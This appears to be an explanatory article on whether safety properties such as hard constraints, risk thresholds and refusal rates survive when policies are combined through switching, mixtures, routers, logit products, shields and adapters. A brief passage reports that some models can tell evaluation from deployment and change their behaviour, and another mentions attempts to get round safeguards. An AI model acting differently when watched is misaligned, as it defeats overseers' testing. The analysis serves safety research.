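# Do safety properties survive when policies are composed after training?

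## What does it mean for safety to survive composition?

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Examples include the controller of a warehouse robot and a language model, whose actions are tokens (words and word fragments). Developers train a policy, check that it is safe enough for its purpose, and then often combine it with something else before anyone uses it. They may add a filter that overrides some of its actions, mix its output with another model's, or load a small set of extra weights that adapts it to a new task. Each of these is a composition operator, a fixed way of making one policy from several parts without retraining the whole. The base policy is the one whose safety was established before the combination. The combined policy needs a separate argument that it is still safe.

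Composition after training is common commercial practice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone, while Mythos is available only to organisations that apply for access.

Components that each pass their own checks can misbehave together. Software engineers encountered an older form of this problem, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the idea to research on programs whose features work alone but clash in combination. For systems of AI agents, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) prove that checking every component separately cannot, in general, guarantee the safety of the whole. A given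 property may still survive a given operator in particular cases, but finding those cases requires exact definitions.

### Policies, episodes and language models

Researchers usually model a policy's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines an MDP by its states, actions, reward function, episode length, distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode begins in a state drawn from the starting distribution. At each step, the policy draws an action and the next state is drawn from the transition probabilities, until the episode ends.

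In that survey, a policy maps the current state to a distribution over actions. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) let a policy depend on the whole history of the episode. This matters for safety because whether another risky action is acceptable can depend on the risks already taken.

A language model fits the definition. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the new state as the old one with that token appended. The transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A special end token stops the episode. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9,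 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.36.

*CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level MDP with a coarser response-level MDP, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. For a single model, both descriptions give every response the same probability. When several models are combined, the probabilities can differ, because combining models token by token is not generally the same as combining their distributions over whole responses, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) point out in *PoEM*.

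The response-level description allows a very small example. Suppose that for one prompt only three outputs are possible. A and B are acceptable, perhaps two correct answers in different styles, and H is harmful. Two models give them these probabilities:

| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Each model's risk, its probability of producing H, is 1%. The models favour opposite outputs, and H is the only output to which they assign the same probability.

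### Four kinds of safety property

A hard constraint requires that a bad event has probability zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety specification as "something bad should never happen" and gives two examples: the water in a tank should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, should stay open for at least three seconds. A violation can be detected from a finite stretch of behaviour, because nothing that happens later can undo it. For episodes of finite length, whether a policy meets a hard constraint depends only on which actions have a probability above zero. Models 1 and 2 both fail a hard constraint against H.

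A risk threshold is more lenient because it allows a bad event up to a stated probability. Wachi and colleagues' survey expresses it as a "joint chance constraint", under which the probability that an episode enters an unsafe state at any step must not exceed a limit ξ. Both models in the example meet a threshold of 1% but not one of 0.5%. One harmful output is compatible with a risk of 1%, so an observer needs many episodes, or knowledge of the probabilities themselves, to tell whether the policy complies. Heck and colleagues describe this difficulty using a tree of possible runs, where the requirement concerns all the branches but a component monitoring the run observes only one path.

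An expected-cost budget limits the average total cost over an episode, where a cost function assigns a number to each action in each state. Many versions discount later costs, so that they weigh less than early ones. An MDP with such budgets is a constrained MDP, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, with several costs that each have their own limit. A delivery robot might have one budget for collisions and another for blocking doorways. The formulation is popular partly because total cost has the same structure as total reward, so researchers can combine the two into one weighted sum and reuse the theory they already have.

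Wachi and colleagues use an inequality between risk and expected cost to turn a risk threshold into something easier to optimise. The risk, meaning the probability of at least one violation, is never greater than the expected number of violations. If every violation has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, limiting the expected cost to 0.01 per episode therefore guarantees a risk of at most 1%. However, a low risk does not guarantee a low expected cost. A policy that commits fifty violations in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, has a risk of 1% and an expected count of 0.5. With A, B and H the two quantities are equal, since an episode has only one step and H can occur only once. An average can also stay low despite a disaster if the disaster is rare enough, which is the usual reason for wanting a guarantee with certainty. According to the same survey, such a guarantee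 usually lowers the reward.

Refusal behaviour is a language model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. Developers measure it by sending the model a set of test prompts and counting how often it declines. The result depends on which prompts they choose, how they sample the responses, and who or what decides that a response counts as a refusal.

### Ways of combining policies

**Switching** uses a rule to decide which policy acts. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. If they flag a request, such as one related to cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. The rule can also pick a model at random. Sampling from that model produces a mixture, in which the probability of each output is the weighted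 average of its probabilities under the individual models.

**Products and logit mixing** multiply the models' probabilities, whereas a mixture averages them. A product of experts is a distribution proportional to the weighted product of several models' probabilities. These products do not add up to 1, so a final step rescales them. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains that, with equal weights, the product corresponds to all the models drawing the same output at once, while the mixture corresponds to drawing from one model picked at random.

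Logit mixing does the same thing one token at a time. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them into probabilities. Exponentiation turns sums into products, so a weighted sum of logits amounts to a weighted product of probabilities. Hamidieh and colleagues use logit mixing to preview a model without training it. They start with a reference model and several versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards, fit the weights on a small sample of scored responses, and combine the models' logits at every token.

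**Shields** block or replace a policy's unsafe actions at run time. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can act before the policy, giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, correcting unsafe choices. Either way, it must plan ahead. In their example, a car is heading for a cliff and braking at the edge is too late, so the shield must rule out every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history and the policy's proposed distribution over actions and returns the same distribution or a different one, so it turns any policy into another policy.

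An **adapter** is a small set of weights added to a model to change its behaviour. The best-known design is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes as a common technique for fine-tuning large models. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights, W₀, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of that matrix. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021) leaves W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

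A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has about 98,000. When Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of GPT-3 and a hundred adapters therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can swap adapters on a running system, or add BA to W₀ permanently, after which the model runs at its original speed and the adapter is no longer a separate part. A small adapter file can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because low rank restricts the directions in which a layer can move but not how far it moves.

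**Merging** makes one model by averaging or adding the weights of several. People often merge adapters by averaging them; Hamidieh and colleagues note that users choose the proportions themselves and that results get worse as the number of models grows. Averaging weights differs from averaging output probabilities because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Mixtures, products and shields leave the parts intact, so a theorem can start from the probabilities those parts assign, but a merged or adapted model has new probabilities that no simple formula derives from the old ones.

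### How a property can survive

Every claim that safety survives composition has an if-then form, in which the whole has a certain property if the parts have certain properties. The claims differ in how strong their assumptions about the parts are.

In the strongest sense, a safety property survives composition if one component secures it whatever the other component is, even a badly trained or hostile policy. Alshiekh and colleagues claim this kind of independence for shields and hard constraints, since their guarantee requires only mild assumptions about the underlying learning algorithm. An engineer with such a guarantee can replace the policy without redoing the safety analysis, provided the model of the environment is still right.

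Other properties hold only if every part has them. If neither of two models can produce H, a system that picks one of them at random cannot produce it either, but if even one model can, so can the system. Somebody therefore has to check every part, and check again whenever a part changes.

A property may also survive with a worse constant. For example, each part might have a risk of at most ε and the whole a risk of at most Kε, where K is greater than 1. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a guarantee of this general type. Its procedure for combining k models keeps the risk competitive with that of the safest s among them, and in exchange it sometimes abstains from answering. The usefulness of such a bound depends on K. When ε is 1%, a factor of 3 may be tolerable, but a factor of 100 makes the bound meaningless, because it only limits the risk to 100%. A hard constraint,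 which requires zero risk, is guaranteed to survive if the bound only multiplies the risk, but not if the bound also adds a fixed amount, however small.

The same operator can fall under different headings for different properties, so the question "is it safe to combine these models?" has no good answer without naming the property. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a property survives composition, but successful trials can't prove the claim, however many there are.

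### Proofs and test scores

A proof covers every episode that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried, but its guarantee depends on those assumptions being right. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues relies on a simplified model of the environment that must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. If the road is icier than the model allows, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that road, so the car may go over the cliff.

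A test score can be used to estimate how often something happens on inputs like the tested ones. If a model passes 1,000 independent test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Smaller samples mislead more easily. Model 1 has a 1% risk of producing H, so someone who draws a hundred outputs from it will see no H with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and could report a perfect score.

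Such calculations also depend on use resembling the test. Some users of a public language model search for prompts that the testers missed. The model itself may also behave differently in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert assessment, notes that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

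Anthropic's evidence for Claude Fable 5 is strong evidence of a low failure rate under the tested conditions, but it falls well short of establishing a hard constraint. In an outside partner's tests, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when they used publicly known methods of getting round safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing, with rewards on offer, produced no method that worked universally. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic itself considers complete prevention probably impossible.

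Composition widens the gap between proofs and measurements as evidence of safety. A theorem about a composition operator derives a property of the whole from properties of the parts. Refusal rates come with no such rule, so a developer who loads an adapter onto a base policy needs a new test to learn the combined model's rate. If a theorem's premise, such as "each part has a risk of at most 1%", rests on a sample of prompts, its conclusion about the combined system is only as secure as that sample.

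## Does a system that switches between safe policies stay safe?

The simplest composition operators leave every policy unchanged and only choose which one acts. The combined system's safety depends largely on when they choose. If the system picks one policy for the whole episode, it still meets the risk thresholds and expected-cost budgets that each policy meets on its own. If it picks again at every step, it can violate even a hard constraint. A router, which picks according to the state, can combine two policies that each fail half the time into a system that always fails.

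### One policy for the whole episode

A system can draw policy 1 with probability w₁, policy 2 with probability w₂ and so on, then follow the drawn policy until the episode ends. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an episodic mixture. Its risk is the weighted average of its members' risks, w₁ × risk₁ + w₂ × risk₂ + …. This average can't exceed the largest of those risks, so if every member meets a risk threshold, the mixture meets it too. This includes hard constraints, which are thresholds of zero. If a coin toss decides whether Model 1 or Model 2 from the earlier example answers, outputs A and B each have a probability of 49.5%, and the harmful output H stays at 1%.

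For expected-cost budgets, the proof uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines it for episodes of fixed length as q_h(s, a), the probability that at step h the system is in state s and takes action a. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the cost of that action in that state, and adding everything up, gives the expected total cost:

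expected cost = Σ q_h(s, a) × c_h(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

The costs c are fixed and only the occupancy measure q depends on the policy, so the expected cost is linear in q. Each episode of the mixture follows policy i with probability wᵢ, so the mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its members' measures, and its expected cost is the weighted average of their expected costs. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) uses this argument to show that if several policies each earn a required minimum reward on average, so does any episodic mixture of them. The same argument shows that if each policy's expected cost is within a budget, so is the mixture's.

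A mixture can also stay within a budget that one of its policies exceeds. If one delivery robot policy averages 0.2 collisions per episode and a faster one averages 0.6, using the faster one a quarter of the time gives an average of 0.3. Mixtures are useful for getting the most reward within a budget. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), when there is one constraint on a long-run average, some optimal mixture contains at most two deterministic policies.

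The same arithmetic shows how much one unsafe policy raises the risk of a mixture. If the base policy has a risk of 1%, the threshold is 2%, and a second policy always causes harm, the second policy's weight can be at most (2 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 1%. In an equal mixture of ten models, one model that always causes harm brings the risk to at least 10%, whatever the other nine do. Consensus sampling, which a later section describes, is designed to avoid this weakness. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) applies a similar limit to the second policy's weight when a learner can only estimate that policy's safety. The permitted weight rises with the safe policy's margin and falls with the estimation error that the other policy accumulates over an episode.

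These guarantees apply to the system before it draws a policy at random. Li and colleagues note that the policy selected for an episode may itself miss the required standard, and that the guarantee holds only if one accounts for the randomness of the selection. With a 1% weight on a policy that always causes harm, 99 episodes in 100 may be harmless, but anyone who gets the harmful policy has it for the whole episode. If the system draws only once per customer, about one customer in a hundred gets the harmful policy every time.

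### A new draw at every step

Li and colleagues also define a step mixture, in which the probability of each action in each state is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two policies. The system makes a fresh draw at every step. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) lets the weight depend on the state. A person and an autonomous controller share a robot, and a function b(s) between 0 and 1 gives the weight of the person's strategy in state s. A constant b produces a step mixture, and a b that is always 0 or 1 produces a router.

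Step-level mixing can break a hard constraint even when each policy satisfies it. In a small example, a robot is two steps away from a pillar and directly in line with it. At each step it moves forward and also one cell to the left or right. One policy always goes left and the other always goes right, so either one alone takes the robot past the pillar with no risk of collision. If the robot alternates between them, its sideways moves cancel and it hits the pillar. If it picks a policy at random at each step, choosing the left-going one with probability w, it collides with probability 2w(1 − w), which is 50% when w is 0.5 and still 18% when w is 0.9.

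An episodic mixture of the same two policies never collides. The step mixture collides because it reaches a position to one side of the pillar and then switches to a policy that would never have gone there. The second policy's usual action is dangerous in that position, but its safety record does not show this.

Averaging the actions, instead of drawing one, leads to a similar failure, since the average of "steer left" and "steer right" is "straight ahead". *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the weighted average of a safe human path and a safe autonomous path can be unsafe. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) looked for such cases in a shared-control task with an obstacle, and found collisions even when the simulated human was nearly optimal. The human's and the robot's inputs were each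 collision-free but sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle.

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. Averaging policies' action probabilities changes which states the system visits, so the resulting occupancy measure is not simply the average of the original ones. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) rejects results in three earlier papers because their proofs treat the average of several policies' costs as the cost of the averaged policy. This criticism seems too harsh for two of them, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) and *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), which define a mixed policy as a single policy drawn at random and kept for the whole episode. The step is valid under that definition, but it fails for anyone who implements the result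 by averaging action probabilities in each state.

A single policy can replace an episodic mixture with the same expected costs, and *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) includes such a conversion in one of its algorithms. The conversion averages the members' occupancy measures, then gets the action probabilities by dividing the averaged q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s at step h. Each member's weight in a state is then proportional to how likely that member was to be there. In the pillar example, the resulting policy tosses a coin at the first step. After a move to the left it keeps going left, because only the left-going policy ever reaches that position.

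Step-level mixing with fixed weights is harmless when the policies differ at only one step. Li and colleagues use this in StepMix, an algorithm that must keep the expected reward of every episode above a minimum while it learns. StepMix constructs a series of policies that follow a trusted baseline for the first h steps and a more ambitious policy afterwards, with a different h for each. It mixes only two neighbouring policies, which differ at a single step. Only the draw at that step matters, so the system could equally make it at the start of the episode. In simulations with five states and three-step episodes, neither StepMix nor its per-episode counterpart fell below the minimum, whereas a learner without the constraint did in its early episodes.

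### Safe from every state the system can reach

Hard constraints survive switching if each policy is safe when started from any state that the combined system can reach, not only from the states it would reach by itself. Whichever policy acts in a reachable state is safe from there, so its action cannot lead to the bad event. The next state is also reachable, so the same argument applies again. The robot could switch freely between policies if each one, when started to one side of the pillar, continued past it on that side. For constraints that depend on the past, such as keeping a valve open for three seconds, the state has to include the relevant history. For a language model, the state is the text so far, so a model that takes turns with another must be safe when continuing text that it would never have written.

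Control engineers have used a version of this condition in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a fast but unverified controller with a verified backup. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, the design depends on a set of recoverable states, and from any state in the set the backup keeps the system inside it forever. A decision module checks each action the fast controller proposes and switches to the backup before the system can leave the set. To make sure the switch happens in time, engineers commonly shrink the set by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step. They have to verify the backup and the switching rule, but not the fast controller.

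A system that switches to a backup policy can become unsafe if the switching rule checks only whether the next state is safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states. The backup can hold the system in the starting state, but from anywhere else it takes the system to the unsafe state. A rule that looks one step ahead allows the untrusted controller to act first because the next state is still safe, but the backup then can't keep the system out of the unsafe state. Requiring the next state to be recoverable, meaning that the backup can keep the system safe from there, removes the problem. This requirement can be more cautious than necessary. The same paper describes a system in which using the untrusted controller at every step is safe and earns more reward than the rule that stays within a recoverable set.

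Having several backups can reduce this drawback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), different backups may cover different regions, and the system accepts a proposed action if at least one backup can certify a safe recovery from the resulting state. Switching among the backups needs its own proof. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) provides one for linear systems. Each controller has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks as the system recovers, and at each step the system activates the controller that gives the largest decrease. The resulting recovery is safe and meets its deadline, though it may not be the fastest possible.

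The repair works less well for risk thresholds, because small risks add up. If every policy has a risk of at most 1% from every state, an episode with at most m switches has a total risk of at most (m + 1)%, since each stretch between switches adds at most 1%. Suppose one policy takes a 1% risk in room X, moves to room Y and stops there, while another takes a 1% risk in Y, moves to X and stops there. Each policy meets the 1% limit from either room. But a router that uses the first policy in X and the second in Y keeps the robot moving between the rooms, and an accident eventually becomes almost certain.

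### A router that chooses by state

A router can exceed a risk threshold even if it makes only one choice per episode. Heck and colleagues give an example with five states. The system starts in s₀ and moves to s₁ or s₂, each with probability 0.5. In either state, the policy can choose a safe action, which ends the episode well, or an unsafe one, which leads to the bad state.

| | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Risk |
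|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | unsafe | safe | 0.5 |
| Policy 2 | safe | unsafe | 0.5 |
| Router using policy 1 in s₁ and policy 2 in s₂ | unsafe | unsafe | 1 |
| Router using policy 2 in s₁ and policy 1 in s₂ | safe | safe | 0 |

Both policies meet a threshold of 0.5. In each state, the first router follows one of the two policies, yet it always reaches the bad state. The second router combines the same policies and never reaches it, so we can infer very little about a router's risk from its members' overall risks. Choosing between the policies with a fair coin toss in s₁ or s₂ would give a risk of 0.5, the same as an episodic mixture, because each episode contains only one decision that matters.

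Heck and colleagues describe such combinations using what they call history mixing. A history records an episode's states and actions so far, along with the probabilities the policy used to choose each action. It is consistent with a policy if that policy would have used the same probabilities at every step. The history mixing of a set of policies contains every policy whose histories are each consistent with at least one member of the set. Each episode therefore looks as if a single member produced all of it, though different episodes may match different members. The first router in the table qualifies, since its episodes through s₁ match policy 1 and those through s₂ match policy 2. The robot that alternates in front of the pillar does not, because neither of its policies would ever move left and then right.

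A hard constraint is closed under history mixing. If every member satisfies it, so does every policy in the mixing, because any bad episode would have to match a member's, and no member has one. A risk threshold is not closed, because it limits the total probability of all the bad branches. All of policy 1's allowed risk comes from s₁ and all of policy 2's comes from s₂, and the router incurs both. The router's risk is still at most the sum of the members' risks, because each bad path has the same probability under the router as under the member it matches. With K members that each have a risk of at most ε, the bound is Kε, which the five-state example reaches exactly. The same reasoning applies to expected costs if no cost is negative.

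A component that monitors a single episode can't detect this failure. Heck and colleagues prove that any shield that leaves two policies unchanged must also leave their history mixings unchanged. They use the same five states for an impossibility theorem about shields, which a later section covers.

Routers for language models have the same problem when developers measure risk as an average over many prompts. Suppose half the prompts concern chemistry and half concern computer security. One model gives harmful answers to 2% of the chemistry prompts and none of the security prompts, and a second model does the reverse, so each has an average risk of 1%. A router that chooses between them could have a risk anywhere from zero, if it always picks the safer model for the topic, to 2%, if it always picks the other one. If each model had a risk of at most 1% on every individual prompt, any router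 that chose once per prompt, using only the prompt, would stay within that limit, but average refusal rates don't show that a model meets it.

Switching can be safe, and even optimal, if the designer plans the whole system together. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) covers tasks where the system should reach a goal as often as possible while meeting a safety requirement with at least a stated probability. Xuan and Wang prove that an optimal policy needs only three modes. It starts in a mode that balances the two aims and, once it achieves one, switches to a mode devoted to the other.

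In their example, the policy must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9, and episodes are split equally between two starting places. From the first, each attempt to reach the checkpoint succeeds with probability 0.1, and the policy can keep trying unless it goes to the goal, which is irreversible. The best policy tries until it has visited the checkpoint and then goes to the goal. From the second, it can reach only one of the two, and it chooses the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Overall, it visits the checkpoint in 90% of episodes and reaches the goal in 60%. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time can't do this, because it has no record of whether it has already visited the checkpoint. Xuan and Wang add that record to the state and then calculate the switching rule with a linear program that covers all the branches at once.

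## What does multiplying policies or adding their logits preserve?

When a system switches between policies, a single policy chooses each action. In a product of experts, all the policies influence every choice, and one policy can make an output unlikely even if the others favour it. A cautious policy can block a harmful output completely by giving it a probability of exactly zero. If the probability is only small, the harmful output can become much more likely in the product than under any of the individual policies, because multiplication also shrinks the probabilities of safe outputs, and the results are then scaled up to sum to one.

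### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Softmax turns model i's logit zᵢ(y) for an output y into the probability pᵢ(y) = exp(zᵢ(y)) / Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the sum of the exponentials over all outputs. It follows that exp(zᵢ(y)) = Sᵢ × pᵢ(y). For two models with weights w₁ and w₂, exponentiating the weighted sum of the logits therefore gives

exp(w₁z₁(y) + w₂z₂(y)) = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂.

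The S terms are the same for every output, so they cancel when softmax rescales the result. This leaves

p(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ / Z,

where the normaliser Z is the sum of p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ over all outputs.

Statisticians use the same formula to combine the opinions of several experts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a survey of such methods, calls it log-linear pooling when the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If all the experts hold the same opinion, the pool reproduces it. Applying the same filter to every expert before pooling has the same effect as filtering the pool. If two models each make H a hundred times less likely relative to other outputs, their pool does too. If only one does and the weights are equal, the pool makes H only ten times less likely, because the square root of 100 is 10.

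### Exact zeros survive

If model 1 has a positive weight and gives H a probability of zero, then p₁(H)^w₁ is zero, and so is the product, whatever probabilities the other models give H. A mixture gives H a probability of zero only if every model with a positive weight does.

The same result protects hard constraints over whole episodes, even if the system multiplies the policies' probabilities at every step. When all the weights are positive, the product can only take actions that each of its policies might take in that situation. Any episode it generates is therefore possible under each policy, so if one policy never causes the bad event, neither does the product. A step mixture doesn't protect hard constraints this way, so the robot in the earlier example could hit a pillar that both of its policies avoided.

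However, the policies may have no actions in common. One of the robot's policies only moves left and the other only moves right, so their product gives every move a probability of zero. Z is then zero, and the formula is undefined. The *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* survey notes that statisticians usually avoid this problem by requiring every expert to give every possibility a positive probability. A deployed system instead needs a fallback, such as abstention, and the fallback must also be safe. For example, stopping suddenly may be safe for a robot in a warehouse but not on a motorway.

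A zero survives only if it is exact. Softmax never produces an exact zero from a finite logit, because an exponential is always positive. Developers get exact zeros by masking, which removes an action from the options or sets its logit to minus infinity. For example, they might mask every move that would take a robot outside its work area. Refusal training, by contrast, makes harmful responses less likely but leaves their probabilities above zero.

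The same is true of many robot policies. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used maximum-entropy training, which rewards a policy partly for keeping its actions varied and gives every action a non-zero probability. It combined a policy for stacking Lego bricks with one for avoiding a tower of bricks, and the robot stacked around the obstacle without further training. The zero-preservation result does not apply to this robot, because its avoidance policy makes collisions unlikely but does not rule them out.

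### Small risks can grow

For small probabilities there is an upper bound, which follows from Hölder's inequality. Suppose no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The inequality says that if we take the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each harmful output and add up the results, the total is at most the weighted geometric mean of the models' risks:

Σ p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ ≤ risk₁^w₁ × risk₂^w₂, summed over harmful outputs.

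Dividing both sides by Z gives the bound on the product:

risk of the product ≤ risk₁^w₁ × risk₂^w₂ / Z.

Applying the inequality to all outputs, harmful or not, shows that Z is at most 1. It equals 1 only if the models are identical, a fact that Hamidieh and colleagues use to analyze image generators. Z therefore measures overlap, or how much probability the models place on the same outputs. If each model has a risk of at most ε, the product's risk is at most ε/Z, so the safety property survives with constant K = 1/Z.

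In the earlier example, Model 1 gives A, B and H probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and Model 2 swaps the values for A and B. With equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.98 × 0.01), or about 0.099, for both A and B, and √(0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01 for H. Z is the sum of the three, about 0.208, so H ends up with a probability of 0.01/0.208, or about 4.8%. H's probability rises because each model gives only 0.01 to the safe answer the other strongly prefers, which lowers the geometric means for A and B, while H's geometric mean stays at the 0.01 that both models gave it.

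Multiplying two policies can make a rare harmful answer certain if each model gives zero probability to the other's most likely answer. Suppose Model 1 chooses A with probability 0.99, Model 2 chooses B with probability 0.99, and both choose the harmful answer H with probability 0.01. The product gives A and B zero probability, so the combined system always chooses H.

The risks of the parts are therefore not enough to determine a product's risk. With equal weights, two models that each have a 1% risk can give a product with a risk of 1% if they are identical, 4.8% in the first example, or 100% in the second. The *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* survey proves that a mixture with fixed weights is the only pooling rule under which the probability of every event depends only on the probabilities that the experts give that event. With any other rule, a safety case also needs information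 about how the experts distribute probability among the safe outputs.

Products have an advantage when one expert is much safer than the other. If the risks are 1% and 0.0001%, an equal mixture has a risk of about 0.5%, while the geometric mean is 0.01%. The product is certain to be safer than the mixture if Z is above about 0.02.

The bound still holds if the weights sum to more than 1, as they do when someone simply adds two models' logits. But Z can then be far below 1 even for identical models, so the risk can grow even when the models agree. In *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models*, Blohm and Garg (2026) criticise reading such products as a logical "and". "X and X" should mean the same as X, but multiplying a distribution by itself squares its probabilities and makes the most likely outputs even more likely. Adding the logits reduces the risk in the A, B, H example to about 0.5%,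 because A and B are each more likely than H in one model and no less likely in the other. But suppose a model has one harmful output with a probability of 1% and a thousand safe ones with a probability of about 0.1% each. The harmful output is then the most likely one, and adding the logits of two copies of the model raises the risk from 1% to about 9%.

Blohm and Garg propose other operators that behave more like logic. In the limiting case, an output's combined score is the smaller of its two probabilities, so combining a model with itself changes nothing. But the scores still need rescaling to sum to one. With Models 1 and 2, the smaller probability is 0.01 for each of A, B and H, so rescaling gives H a probability of one third.

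### Dividing out a reference model

Hamidieh and colleagues use a version of the product that takes account of the reference model from which all their experts start. It follows from the way developers train such experts. The objective rewards good outputs and penalises distance from the reference:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

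Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z_r.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z_r − β × KL(π, π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents this kind of training as a search for the policy closest to π*, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calls π* a "tilted" distribution.

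For an expert πₖ that has reached its optimum, the ratio πₖ(y)/π_ref(y) is therefore proportional to exp(rₖ(y)/β), so it reveals the reward up to a constant. If a developer wants the policy for the combined reward α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, the exponentials multiply and the answer is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π₁(y)/π_ref(y))^α₁ × (π₂(y)/π_ref(y))^α₂.

If the weights sum to 1, the reference cancels and the ordinary product remains. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. If the weights sum to more than 1, the formula divides by the reference, which can raise the risk far more. The following table shows Models 1 and 2 combined at full weight (α₁ = α₂ = 1) with a reference that hardly ever produces H.

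| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |
| Model 1 ÷ reference | 1.96 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Model 2 ÷ reference | 0.02 | 1.96 | 10 |
| Product of the three rows above | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| After rescaling | 14% | 14% | 72% |

The formula is working correctly here. Both training runs made H ten times more likely, so both rewards must favour it, and H has the highest combined reward of the three outputs. A model trained to the optimum on the sum of the two rewards would also produce H 72% of the time. A developer who tested either expert would find a risk of only 1% and could easily miss the tenfold increase.

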